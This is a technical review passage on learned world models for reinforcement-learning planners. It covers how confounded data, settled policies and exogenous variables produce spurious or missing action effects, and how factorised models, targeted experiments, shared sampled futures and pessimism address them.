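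Records of someone else's actions can be just as good if they contain everything that influenced those actions. The Go program AlphaGo first trained on games between human masters, and in Go both players see the whole board.

Even from its own experience, an agent can't directly tell what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose the healthy player keeps the puck and the team scores a moment later. The goal shows that the goalkeeper was unfit, so an earlier shot would have scored with probability 1 instead of 1/2. Working this out requires a causal model as well as the conditional probabilities, but a planner doesn't need the answer to choose its next action.

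### Where the argument can fail

The derivation requires the model to condition on all of h. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes an environment in which an agent's first action leads to one of two states that look identical. One state always leads to outcome A and the other to outcome B, whatever the agent does next. If a model receives only the current observation, its best estimate of the probability of A is how often the policy chose the first action that leads to A, so the estimate changes with the policy.

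If the policy also has a memory, this becomes spurious action dependence. Suppose the agent picks one of two actions at random and repeats it at the second step with probability 0.9, and only the first action affects the outcome. A model that isn't given the first action will predict outcome A with probability 0.9 for one choice of second action and 0.1 for the other, although the second action has no effect. Giving the model the agent's full history removes the error, as does recording an intermediate quantity such as the intended action.

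An agent's learned parameters are a form of memory too. Suppose a household robot has no thermometer or calendar, but learns from complaints to open the windows in summer and close them in winter. Open windows would coincide with warm weather in the whole year's data, so a model trained on that data could predict that opening a window warms the street.

Another objection is that an agent may not know why it acts. Schulte and Poupart give the example of a gambler who takes bigger risks when drunk without noticing the cause. They reply that a program's interface defines its inputs, so such hidden causes are unlikely in software. That answer holds for the commands a program issues. If a robot's log instead records wheel speed, a patch of ice can affect both the recorded "action" and what happens next. A human safety driver who takes over the controls also brings in outside information, so that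 data needs the same caution as any other demonstration.

An agent's own records can also lack examples of some actions in some situations. The hockey player never shoots when injured, so their records cannot show what such a shot would do.

### Habits that a settled policy creates

A model can receive all the information it needs and still learn to ignore part of it. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how this happens because an agent's own routine makes some of the information redundant.

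The main example is a maze called Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and must go to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It can remember the signal along the way. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. After some training, the agent takes one route when the signal is green and another when it is purple. From then on, its location shows which signal it saw, so its network no longer has to store the colour.

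The researchers tested this by adding ice that pushes the agent from one route to the other. They compared two common learning methods: PPO, which trains only on data from the current policy, and DQN, which trains on a stored buffer that can include data from earlier policies. Over ten runs, PPO's average score in the icy maze rose at first, then fell once the agent had settled on its two routes. DQN kept doing well with a buffer of 100,000 steps but not with one of 10,000, which soon held little besides data from the latest routine. Swapping the remembered signal confirmed the cause. Early in training, the swap strongly changed what the PPO agent did at the decisive point in the maze, but by the end it made no difference there.

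Suau and colleagues call the effect policy confounding. If Φ is the part of the state that the network still uses, the policy confounds it when

P^π(next Φ | Φ, a) ≠ P^π(next Φ | do(Φ), a)

or when the same inequality holds for the reward. Here the intervention sets features of the state, such as the agent's location, instead of the action. These agents also learned policies and action values, not dynamics models. A dynamics model trained on the same routine could make a related error, though. If it ignored the signal, it would predict a reward of 1 at the end of either route, as though the agent's choice of route determined which goal pays. A planner that had just seen the green signal would then rate both routes equally, and taking the purple one would cost it 2.

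This is compatible with Schulte and Poupart's argument, which concerns predictions that condition on everything the policy used. The network had access to the signal, but using it would not have improved predictions on the recent training data.

Some randomness can prevent the habit. In the maze, DQN worked with the small buffer when 10% of its actions stayed random, and PPO worked when random actions replaced 20% of its own. This was not enough in Key2Door, where an agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. The test starts the agent near the door without the key. A few random steps probably almost never produce that start, because the agent would have to miss the key and then walk the length of the corridor.

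Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, finds that the training signal matters too. Many methods train on an action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value of the situation. The advantage contains a factor of one minus the frequency of that state-action pair among all the pairs the network treats as alike. A pair that makes up 95% of them gets a factor of 0.05, while one that makes up 5% gets 0.95, so rare departures from routine count for more. In three simple environments, agents trained on advantages coped with unfamiliar routes, while agents trained on action values did not. Training on advantages can't be a complete cure, since PPO normally does this and still failed in the earlier tests. Suau reports that batch size and the scaling of advantages also affect what the agent learns.

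Some correlations persist whatever the agent does. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) describes a simple simulation in which a lever moves a door, an indicator light follows the door, and only the door affects the reward. A standard model-based agent that learned by acting earned 18.6 per episode. Reversing the light's response to the door reduced this to 1.3, because the agent's reward model had come to rely on the light. The lever does affect the light, through the door, so the false link is from the light to the reward. The agent had no action that could change the light without moving the door.

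### Experiments that break a correlation

Even when an agent can separate two variables, it may hardly ever do so by accident. Volodin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can reach a reward by a short route or a long one. Its first action determines the route. The long route requires n further correct choices, and any wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. Two clues can appear just before the reward. One appears on either route with probability 1 − p, and the other always appears on the short route and never on the long one.

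With two equally likely actions, each attempt from the start completes the long route with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ and takes the short one with probability 1/2. All other attempts return to the start, so the share of episodes that end by the long route is

(1/2ⁿ⁺¹) / (1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/2) = 1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

which is of order 1/2ⁿ. For n = 10, that is about one episode in a thousand, and for n = 20 about one in a million. A model that relies on the short-route clue is wrong only in those episodes. If p is 0.05, this clue gives fewer errors than the general one from n = 5 onwards, so a model trained on random actions will prefer it. An agent that deliberately takes the long route gets there every time, and its data shows at once that the reward doesn't depend on the short-route clue.

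If some model fits the data from every policy perfectly, random actions are enough in principle to find it, because they eventually include every sequence. When the clues are noisy, no model fits perfectly, and the best one depends on how often each case occurs.

Volodin and colleagues designed a method that looks for the cases its current model gets wrong:

1. Collect data with random actions and fit a model that predicts each feature of the environment from the features one step earlier, dropping weak links.
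2. Give the agent a reward for producing evidence against this model.
3. Train the agent on that reward and add the data it collects to the existing data.
4. Refit the model and repeat.

They tried three such rewards. "Loss" rewards the agent when the model predicts badly. "Edge" rewards it for breaking one supposed link, for example by having many keys and low health at the same time. "Node" rewards it for setting one feature to a chosen value while otherwise behaving much as before.

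The tests used three small grid worlds in which an agent loses health at every step, eats food to restore it, and uses keys to open chests. In one, items appeared in random places, and random actions were enough to find the correct links. In the other two, the agent usually had a key by the time it reached the food. The food sensor was also unreliable, so "food and a key" predicted a rise in health better than food alone. As a result, the model linked keys to better health, and a planner using it might collect keys to stay alive. To find the mistake, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat.

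In those two worlds, the experimental rewards led to the correct model more often than random actions or ordinary reward-seeking, which hardly ever did. "Loss" worked best in the smaller world. With "Edge" and "Node", the agent learned quickly only after it had picked the right link to test, and both rewards stopped working well as the number of features grew. The researchers used only ten runs per setting and hand-designed features, and they checked whether the links were correct but didn't measure whether planning improved.

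### Experiments for larger models

*OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to an 8-billion-parameter video model of Minecraft. During training, the simulator runs 32 worlds at once. It splits each world into eight branches and carries out a different random action sequence in each for just under a second. The model's prediction error indicates how hard each branch is, and one branch per world continues as training data.

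Picking the branch with the largest error worked worse than picking at random. In an early comparison, the model moved and turned the camera as commanded in 40% of steps after training on the highest-error branches, compared with 49% after training on random ones. A large error can come from complicated scenery or unpredictable events, and neither teaches the model much about actions. The final method therefore subtracts each scene's average error, then pairs difficult scenes with easier actions and simple scenes with harder ones. It also picks a fifth of the branches at random.

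A further training step contrasts the chosen outcome with the most similar-looking outcome of a different action from the same state. The table shows results on a deliberately difficult test set:

| Training data | Movement and turn both correct | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| None from the simulator | 24.0% | 0.69° |
| Random branches | 35.6% | 0.64° |
| Random branches with contrasts | 36.9% | 0.50° |
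| Selected branches | 39.3% | 0.50° |
| Selected branches with contrasts | 42.5% | 0.41° |

These scores measure how well the model follows commands, so they mainly show progress in reducing action insensitivity. Miao and colleagues don't measure whether clouds or animals wrongly change with the action.

Choosing training data by its outcome could even create spurious action dependence. Suppose a lamp comes on in 10% of cases whatever the agent does. The model always predicts the result of pushing badly, but predicts the result of pulling badly only when the lamp comes on. If the training set keeps only the badly predicted cases, the lamp is on in 10% of the pushes and all of the pulls, so the model will learn that pulling turns on the lamp. *OnlineWM* may run this risk because it ranks its branches after seeing their outcomes, although the random picks and balanced selection should reduce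 it. Volodin's agents avoid it because they choose actions before seeing the results and keep all the data.

Zhao and colleagues' agent learns several causal graphs and checks links by changing individual variables. It earns a reward for visiting states where it is uncertain which links exist. The paper proves that experiments can identify a graph if, for every link, at least one experiment sets exactly one of the two linked variables. An experiment that sets both would not show whether either affects the other.

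In one version of the chemistry task with two noisy objects, omitting these checks lowered accuracy in unfamiliar states from 63% to 48%, with large variation between runs. In another version of the task, omitting them changed accuracy by less than two percentage points at every noise level. Zhao and colleagues also note that experiments cannot reach some states and that real experiments cost money.

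### Random actions, targeted experiments and recordings

| Source of data | Cost | Risk while collecting | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of others | Low | None added | Effects of actions, if the model receives everything that influenced them |
| Random actions | Many trials, most of them uninformative | High where a wrong action does damage | Effects in any state that random actions reach often enough |
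| Targeted experiments | Fewer trials, but the agent must decide what to test and how to get there | Depends on the experiment | Whether a particular link is real, even in states that random actions rarely reach |

Random actions can help even when nobody suspects a particular link beforehand. Suau and colleagues point out that they may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems, and that too much noise can change which policy is best. For instance, an agent that sometimes moves at random should keep further from a cliff edge. In a simulator, engineers can vary the environment instead.

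In the coin-toss test at the junction, with 20 approaches per action, the planner would lose an average of 0.5 on each of the 20 moves, or 10 in total. A planner that relies on the false model loses the same amount in 20 approaches. On a real road, though, about ten of the test's 20 moves would be into a red light.

A safer experiment is to wait every time. The false model predicts that the light will turn green after only 10% of waits, but it will turn green after about half of them. At the junction with the road sensor, where moving does change the light, it would turn green after 10%. Twenty approaches would normally be enough to tell the junctions apart, since the light should turn green about ten times without the sensor and about twice with it.

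Combined with the recordings, this result also shows that moving made no difference, on average, to whether the light turned green for the drivers who moved. If every recorded driver had waited, the light would have turned green in 50% of all cases. The half who did wait account for 5 of those percentage points. The other 45 must come from the half who moved, so their lights would have turned green 0.45 / 0.5 = 90% of the time if they had waited, the same rate as when they moved. The calculation assumes that the countdown behaves as it did during recording, and it does not show what effect moving would have had in the cases where drivers waited.

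## Separating what the agent controls from what it does not

A designer may know in advance that a variable is exogenous, as with the weather, or learn it from experiments. Either way, the designer can leave the action out of the dynamics model's network for predicting that variable.

### A model with no route from the action

Write x for the exogenous variables, e for the controllable ones, and a prime for the next step. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call x exogenous if the dynamics factorise as

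P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) P(e′ | e, x, a)

The network for P(x′ | x) receives neither the action nor e. If it received e, the action could still change the forecast of x one step later, because actions change e. With both left out, the forecast of x is the same for every sequence of actions, so spurious action dependence in x is impossible. The model still lets x affect e, as when rain lengthens a car's braking distance.

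At the junction with the hidden countdown, x is the traffic light. The light turned green in 500 of the 1,000 recorded approaches, so a model of this form learns that it turns green with probability 0.5, whatever the car does. This is the correct interventional prediction, and the model learns it from the same confounded recordings, without the countdown as an input. A planner that uses this prediction assigns moving its correct value of −0.5 and therefore waits.

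This works only if the planner computes the reward from the predicted light. A separate network that predicted the reward from the current red light and the action would still learn 0.7 for moving. The factorisation also leaves P(e′ | e, x, a) open to confounding. If a skipper steered against a current that the model cannot observe, predictions of the boat's position would be as wrong as before.

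### Rewards the agent cannot change

Dietterich and colleagues prove a theorem for rewards that split into a sum, with one part that depends only on x and another that can depend on everything:

reward = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a)

Let h be the number of steps left, γ the discount on later rewards, and E an average over the next state. The best achievable value is then also a sum:

V(e, x; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h)

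V_exo(x; h) = r_exo(x) + γ E[V_exo(x′; h−1)]

V_end(e, x; h) = max_a { r_end(e, x, a) + γ E[V_end(e′, x′; h−1)] }

where r_exo and r_end now stand for average rewards. The proof works backwards from the last step. At each step, the terms in V_exo are the same for every action, so they come out of the maximum. A policy that is optimal for r_end alone is therefore optimal for the full reward.

By the theorem, a planner can ignore the exogenous reward but not the exogenous variable, which still appears in V_end. Suppose a walker's reward falls by 3 when rain spoils the view, by another 4 if the walker gets wet, and by 1 for carrying an umbrella. The walker cannot change the rain, so the loss of 3 does not affect whether to carry the umbrella. The walker still needs to know the chance of rain, because carrying the umbrella is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 1/4.

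Dropping the exogenous reward usually speeds up learning, because it removes variation that has nothing to do with the action. Let B_x and B_e be the total exogenous and controllable rewards in one trial. Their bound on the number of trials needed to evaluate a policy falls exactly when

Var(B_x) > −2 Cov(B_x, B_e)

The condition fails if the two parts tend to offset each other. In a test built to violate the condition, the left side was 0.235 and the right side was 0.388. An agent trained on the true controllable reward in that test learned more slowly than one trained on the full reward.

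### Finding the exogenous part in data

A designer may not know which parts of the state are exogenous, or the sensors may mix them with the rest. Dietterich and colleagues look for linear combinations of the state variables that behave as exogenous. The combinations should capture as much of the state's variation as possible, but once the current x is known, neither the action nor e may help predict the next x. To check this, they require the partial correlation to be below 0.05, using it as a simpler stand-in for the conditional mutual information used to test single links.

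One version of the method starts by treating the whole state as exogenous and reduces the number of combinations until the constraint holds. A faster version adds one combination at a time. It searches for combinations that the action doesn't help to predict, then checks each against e as well, since the agent might affect it indirectly. A linear regression then estimates how much of the reward x explains, and the agent learns from the rest.

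One test used a simulator built from five days of hourly data from a mobile network with 105 cells. The agent set the signal strength at which phones could switch frequency bands, and lost reward for each user with low bandwidth. The number of such users depends heavily on how many people are using the network, which the agent cannot control. Agents trained on the estimated controllable reward finished learning in 165 steps. By then, an agent trained on the full reward had made 73% of the same improvement, and needed another 90 steps to catch up. On an artificial problem with 15 exogenous and 15 controllable variables, both versions again beat learning from the full reward.

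These experiments used data the agents collected themselves, and the search could go wrong on recordings of other people. At the junction with the countdown, the squared correlation between the action and the next light is 0.64, so the method would classify the light as controllable. The factorisation corrects a confounded model only if we know that x is exogenous from a source other than the confounded data.

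### Choosing which exogenous variables to keep

Most exogenous variables are irrelevant to a given task. The weather, for example, matters to a robot mowing the lawn but not to one doing laundry. Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez (2019), in *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes*, assume that the agent has a simulator and knows which variables are exogenous. The agent must choose a subset of these to include in its planning model. To score a subset, it plans a policy using the model with that subset, measures the policy's average return in the full simulator, and subtracts a penalty for each variable kept.

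Their theorem gives three conditions under which an optimal plan for the smaller model is also optimal for the full one. The omitted variables must not affect the reward or the controllable state, and they must change independently of the variables kept. The algorithm approximates these conditions in two phases:

1. Hold the rest of the state and the action fixed, vary one exogenous variable, and see whether the reward changes. Keep every variable for which it does.
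2. Add the variable that most improves predictions of the state kept so far, measured by mutual information. Repeat until the gain is negligible or the subset's score stops rising.

The second phase matters when a variable affects the reward only through other variables. In one task, a robot had to reach an object on a table. If other robots couldn't move the object, the algorithm kept only the positions of the objects and a map of occupied places. If they could, it also kept the state of a robot holding the object, because this helped to predict where the object would be.

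Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez tested the method in two simulated environments. Factory has 22 exogenous variables and about 10¹¹ states, and Crowd has 124 variables and about 10⁸⁰ states. The table shows average returns over 50 trials. The simple search adds variables in random order while the score rises.

| Variables kept | Factory | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the simple search | 0 | 188 |
| Those that directly affect the reward | 186 | 260 |
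| Those, plus variables that help to predict them | 226 | 545 |

The simple search failed completely in Factory because several variables were useful only together. In Crowd, the researchers chose a better starting subset for it by hand.

Exogeneity also makes the smaller model easier to learn. The simulator can generate futures for x without a policy, so the estimates do not depend on how an agent behaved. If the agent could control an omitted variable, the estimates would depend on its behavior. This dependence causes errors in partial models such as the one for FuzzyBear.

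### Separate branches for images

A camera image mixes the agent's own motion with everyone else's. *Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) trains a visual world model with three branches. The first predicts a controllable state from its previous value and the action, the second predicts a noncontrollable state from its past alone, and the third represents the static background. Each branch generates an image, and learned masks determine how much each image contributes to every pixel of the final prediction.

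Training steers the agent's motion into the branch with the action by requiring a small network to recover the action from two successive controllable states. The policy receives the current controllable state and forecasts from the action-free branch, which look five steps ahead in the driving experiments. An attention mechanism weights the forecasts by their relevance to the current state. If the designer considers the moving background irrelevant, the policy does not use the action-free branch.

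This architecture does not ensure that the action-free branch models the other cars. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* that the action-conditioned branch sometimes learned all the motion while the action-free branch learned almost nothing. The action can then affect predictions of the background again. Recovering the action from the controllable state ensures that the state contains the agent's motion but doesn't keep anything else out.

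The 2023 version, Iso-Dream++, feeds several hypothetical actions into both branches during training. It penalises differences between the resulting predictions in the branch meant to be action-free, and rewards differences in the other branch. Rewarding differences carries the risk described earlier for methods that increase sensitivity. During planning, the action-free branch always receives an action of zero.

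Both versions did well on simulated movement tasks with real videos playing in the background. The table compares their average scores with those of DreamerV2, which keeps everything in a single state:

| Task | DreamerV2 | Iso-Dream | Iso-Dream++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, spin | 755 | 800 | 938 |
| Hopper, stand | 260 | 746 | 877 |
| Walker, walk | 655 | 911 | 932 |
| Cheetah, run | 475 | 659 | 639 |

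The Hopper scores of DreamerV2 and the first Iso-Dream had standard deviations above 300, so the size of that improvement is uncertain. The agent discarded the action-free branch in these tasks, so the gains come from isolating the background rather than forecasting it.

The driving experiments test whether the forecasts themselves are useful. On a simulated CARLA highway with 30 other vehicles, Iso-Dream++ reached an average return of about 60 after 500,000 steps, compared with 10 for DreamerV2. Denoised-MDP, which also separates information by controllability but doesn't provide forecasts of the noncontrollable part to its policy, reached 25. Iso-Dream++ did clearly worse without the forecasts, but extending them from five steps to 10 or 15 made little difference.

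Pan and colleagues did not measure whether predictions for other vehicles changed with the action. The masks are only partial evidence that they did not. The action-free branch drew most of the other vehicles, but the branch that receives the action also contributed to those pixels, partly because steering moves the camera.

### Processes the agent starts but does not sustain

After a robot switches on a kettle, the water keeps heating while the robot does other things. If the robot chops vegetables in the meantime, a model that attributes each change to the latest action may learn that chopping boils water. Treating the water temperature as exogenous would prevent this error, but the model would then omit the effect of switching on the kettle.

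*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen et al., ICLR 2026) represents heating as a process separate from the robot's actions. Each process has starting conditions, conditions that must continue to hold, an effect, and a probability distribution over the delay before the effect. The paper calls these processes exogenous but notes that the agent can trigger them. The water's temperature is therefore controllable in the sense used here, so the factorisation above doesn't apply to it.

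The robot starts with a set of skills, such as picking up and placing objects, and one or two demonstrations. It then learns the external processes as follows:

1. Divide the recordings wherever some fact about the scene changes, such as a jug becoming full, and group together the segments that end in the same kind of change.
2. Ask a language model to propose conditions that could explain each group.
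3. Choose among the proposals with a Bayesian score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity, and estimate the delays.
4. Plan with the resulting model, attempt the training tasks, and use the new recordings to improve it.

The language model also proposes the facts to track, in the form of short programs. The planner jumps from one change in these facts to the next instead of simulating every moment. One of its options is to wait, so it can start filling a jug, do something else and come back when the jug is full.

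Liang and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments, each with 50 new tasks that had more objects and harder goals than the training tasks. After at most three rounds of practice, the robot solved nearly all the tasks that involved making coffee, toppling dominoes or blowing a ball through a maze with fans. It solved more than 80% of those that involved boiling water or growing plants.

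A comparison planner that represents every change as the result of an action had to learn the external processes as effects of waiting. It did worse, partly because it could not represent the processes' different delays. Even with rules the researchers wrote by hand, a version that assumed the same delay for every process solved almost no tasks.

Some failures in the boiling tasks occurred because the robot learned that water spills if nothing is under the tap, but not that it also spills if the jug there is already full. This is a case of action insensitivity, because a planner using this model would predict no harm from leaving the tap on.

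### Scoring every action against the same futures

A factorised model also changes how a planner should sample. Since candidate actions cannot affect x, the planner can forecast it once:

1. Starting from the current x, sample N possible futures from P(x′ | x).
2. For each candidate action sequence, simulate e through each of those N futures.
3. Average the rewards over the futures and choose the sequence with the highest average.
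4. Carry out its first action, observe the new state and repeat with new samples.

This saves computation, and it prevents the planner from crediting an action with a lucky future. Suppose that in future i, action a earns a total reward of X_i + U_i(a), where X_i is purely exogenous. The planner estimates the difference between actions a and b from N futures. If it samples separate futures for each action, and X is independent of U, the variance of this estimate is

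[2 Var(X) + Var(U(a)) + Var(U(b))] / N

If both actions face the same futures, X_i cancels in every one, leaving

Var(U(a) − U(b)) / N

Suppose a household robot's reward includes the output of the solar panels on the roof, which has a standard deviation of 10. Cleaning always earns 1 more than doing nothing. With 50 separate futures per action, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of √(200/50) = 2. The planner therefore ranks doing nothing above cleaning about 31% of the time, for an average regret of 0.31. Reducing the error rate to 5% would take about 540 futures per action. With shared futures, the estimated difference is exactly 1, even with a single sample.

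Luck matters more when the planner compares many actions. If 100 actions are equally good and the planner samples 50 separate futures for each, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by about 3.5 on average. If the actions share the same 50 futures, all 100 estimates have the same error, so their ranking is unaffected.

A factorised model generates the light's whole future before the planner considers any action, so that future is the same for every action. Fixing the random seed in an ordinary model does not guarantee this, because the same random number can still produce different light states after different actions.

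Testing every plan against the same sampled futures is an old idea. *PEGASUS* (2013) moves all of a simulator's randomness into a set of sampled scenarios, so that every policy faces the same ones. *DESPOT* (2016) builds a search tree from a fixed number of scenarios and warns that the search may overfit them. For example, a driving planner with only five sampled futures might choose a manoeuvre that depends on gaps in traffic that exist in those five but in few others. Testing the chosen plan on fresh futures would reveal the overfitting.

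A planner can use recorded futures instead of sampled ones. The main example in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) is a cloud provider that assigns virtual machines to physical servers. Customers' requests hardly depend on which server handles them, so the provider can replay old requests against any new policy. The request data need not cover every action, because the same recording is valid for all of them. The method assumes that the provider knows exactly how an assignment changes the servers' free capacity.

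Sharing sampled futures between actions doesn't always reduce the variance of their estimated difference. Sinclair and colleagues illustrate sharing with two sailing routes and say that wind typically affects both durations in the same direction, but the average durations in their example move in opposite directions. They are 100 for one route and 1 for the other in an east wind, and 50 and 51 in a west wind. With a 49% chance of an east wind, the variance of the estimated difference is about 1,250/N for separate samples and 2,499/N for shared ones. Sharing always cancels a purely exogenous reward, but it can increase the variance of the rest if the same future helps one action and harms another.

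The planner also has to choose its action before it knows which future will occur, so it must average each action's return over the possible futures and then choose the best action. If it picks the best action for each future first and then averages, it will be optimistic in the same way as a search that picks lucky outcomes. At the junction with the countdown, the best action for each future earns 1 if the light turns green and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5, but no planner that lacks the countdown can earn more than 0 on average.

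Sinclair and colleagues accept some of this optimism to make the computation manageable. They evaluate each immediate action across many recorded futures, assuming that the later actions in each future are the best in hindsight. This overestimates every action's value. The choice is still correct if the overestimates are similar for all actions. They prove that the regret is small in several allocation problems but grows in proportion to the task's length in others.

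In a simulation with 80 servers and real request data, the method kept 4.33 fewer servers active on average than a standard rule that picks the tightest fit. Three ordinary reinforcement learning methods did slightly worse than the rule. On five real clusters, the average saving ranged from 0.02 to 3.20 servers. These gains come from planning with hindsight as well as from shared futures.

### When a controllable variable is classed as exogenous

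The main danger of the factorisation is that a model with no route from the action to x cannot learn a real effect of the action on x. At the junction with the road sensor, where moving does affect the light, half of the recorded approaches also ended in green. A model that treats the light as exogenous therefore predicts green with probability 0.5 for both actions, and the planner waits, although moving is worth 0.7. The resulting regret of 0.7 per approach is larger than the 0.5 caused by spurious action dependence at the other junction, and the recordings from the two junctions look the same.

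Wrongly classing a variable as controllable is easier to correct than wrongly classing it as exogenous. The model still receives the action as an input, and with enough data from random actions it can learn to ignore that input. More data won't fix a variable wrongly classed as exogenous, because the model doesn't receive the action when predicting it. The planner can detect this mistake by checking whether its forecast errors depend on its actions. At the junction with the sensor, the experiment of always waiting would reveal it.

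People are the hardest case because they react to the agent only sometimes. Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez acknowledge that the other robots in their environments would typically respond to the agent, but treat them as exogenous to keep planning manageable. Pan and colleagues found that this assumption can make a driving agent miss chances to overtake. If its model assumed that other cars would never slow down for it, the agent tended to stay behind the vehicle in front in heavy traffic.

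Iso-Dream++ therefore adds a gate between its branches. At each step, a small network takes both states as input and determines whether the controllable state can influence the next noncontrollable state. With the gate, the agent overtook other cars more flexibly. But when the gate is open, actions can indirectly affect the forecasts of those cars, so the architecture no longer rules out spurious action dependence.

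### What the guarantees assume

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on how many trials an agent needs to learn when it doesn't know which variables are exogenous. In its setting, the ExoMDP, there are d variables, at most k of them controllable, and each variable has S possible values. The paper's algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best using a number of trials that grows polynomially with Sᵏ, the number of actions, the length of the task and 1/ε, but only with the logarithm of d. With 100 yes-or-no variables, three of them controllable, Sᵏ is 8, while a method that treated every combination of the 100 variables as a separate state would have about 10³⁰ states.

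The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The exogenous variables affect neither the reward nor the controllable variables. They are irrelevant as well as exogenous, like birds flying over a forest path, so the result doesn't cover the rain and the umbrella.
- The agent observes the whole state, and each variable has finitely many values.
- The agent knows an upper limit on the number of controllable variables.
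- Some policy reaches each controllable state with at least a known minimum probability, unless that state is impossible to reach. The number of trials also grows as this minimum shrinks.

The algorithm builds up a set of variables that are controllable with high probability, and stops when these are enough to reach every controllable state. It does not try to prove that a variable is exogenous because, as Efroni and colleagues explain, the agent's effect on the variable might be too small to detect, or might occur only in a state that takes careful planning to reach. While exploring, the algorithm uses policies that respond only to variables in the set. A policy that also responded to exogenous variables would create correlations between them and the controllable ones, much as the drivers' use of the countdown did at the junction.

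Other guarantees cover exogenous variables that do matter, but they assume that the agent knows more. In inventory control, a shop's orders change its stock but not its customers' demand. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that once the agent knows the demand, it can calculate the next stock level and the reward exactly, so it only has to learn the demand. Sinclair and colleagues point out that such an agent doesn't need to try out actions, because it can use each day's demand to calculate what every possible order would have earned.

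Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, study systems in which exogenous variables account for most of the randomness. They prove that the main terms in the regret accumulated during learning depend on the number of exogenous states, not the number of controllable ones. No algorithm can improve on this dependence.

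## Choosing actions when a predicted effect is doubtful

When a designer knows that a variable is exogenous, the planner can assume that its actions don't affect that variable. For other variables, it may have to rely on predicted effects that nobody has checked. Planning makes errors in those predictions more harmful because the search favours actions whose value the model overestimates.

### Why planning magnifies errors

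Write J(a) for the predicted value of action a, J\*(a) for its true value, and e(a) = J(a) − J\*(a) for the model's error. Let â be the action the planner chooses and a\* the best one. The planner rated â at least as highly as a\*, so

J\*(a\*) − J\*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a\*)

The left side is the regret. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang et al., 2026) proves this bound for a driving planner. An error that adds the same amount to every action's value cancels on the right side. The error from spurious action dependence differs between actions, so it does not cancel if the variable affects the reward. At the junction with the hidden countdown, the model overestimates the value of moving by 0.7 − (−0.5) = 1.2 and estimates the value of waiting correctly. The bound is therefore 1.2, and the actual regret is 0.5.

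Choosing the action with the highest prediction also causes overestimates, even when the model's error averages zero for every action. Qu and colleagues prove that in this case the planner overestimates the action it selects by at least the expected regret, on average. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse.

The more candidate actions a planner compares, the more it overestimates the one it picks. If N actions are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this overestimate grows roughly as σ√(2 log N), according to *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It averages about 1.5σ for 10 actions, 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000.

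A larger search can still improve results if the model's errors are small. Jia and colleagues quadrupled the search size of a planner that used the world model DINO-WM. On the block-pushing task Push-T, successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, successes fell from 45 to 43 out of 112, even though the larger search found plans with better predicted outcomes in 108 of the 112. With a second world model, successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, but this change could be due to chance.

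To find out why plans failed, Jia and colleagues had the model score a solution they knew worked. In 17 of 20 failures on Push-T, the model scored this solution above every candidate they had recorded, so the search had missed it. In all 67 failures on Metaworld, the model scored some other candidate at least as highly, so searching harder cannot fix those failures. Executing the average of 30 similar demonstration segments, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, while using the model to choose one of the 30 solved at most 87. The segments were chosen to end where the robot's hand needed to be, and without that information averaging solved only 13 tasks.

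A model that is accurate on its training data can still predict a benefit that doesn't exist. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with an accurate, calibrated model, randomly assigned treatments, and separate data for fitting and evaluation. The treatment that looks best has no benefit, because choosing the best prediction selects for errors where data is sparse.

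Deng and colleagues note that a confounder can also make an action look worse than it is. For example, a drug that doctors give mainly to the sickest patients may appear harmful. A planner that relies on a model with this error will avoid the drug, so it never collects the evidence that would correct it.

### Scarce data and hidden confounding

The usual response to scarce data is pessimism, which means lowering an action's value more when the model is less certain about it. Engineers often measure this uncertainty by training several copies of the model on different samples of the data, called an ensemble, and checking how much the copies disagree.

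At the junction, the copies all make the same wrong prediction. With 500 recorded cases of moving forward, the estimated probability of green, 0.9, has a standard error of about 0.013. The value of moving is three times this probability minus 2, so subtracting two standard errors from the probability lowers the value only from 0.7 to 0.62, and the planner still moves. With 100 times as much data, the pessimistic value rises to 0.69. Checking support doesn't reveal the error either, because drivers moved forward in half of the recordings.

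Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, call doubt of this kind delphic uncertainty. They define a compatible world as any combination of hidden variable, behaviour policy and dynamics that would produce the same recordings, and split the variance of an action's estimated value into three parts:

total variance = randomness of outcomes + doubt from limited data + disagreement between compatible worlds

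Unlimited data removes the middle term but does not change the last one. Suppose the junction with the countdown and the one with the road sensor are two equally likely compatible worlds. Moving is worth −0.5 in one and 0.7 in the other, so its value has a variance of 0.36 across the two worlds. Pace and colleagues subtract a multiple λ of this variance from the ordinary estimate, which gives 0.7 − 0.36λ here. The planner therefore waits once λ exceeds about 1.9.

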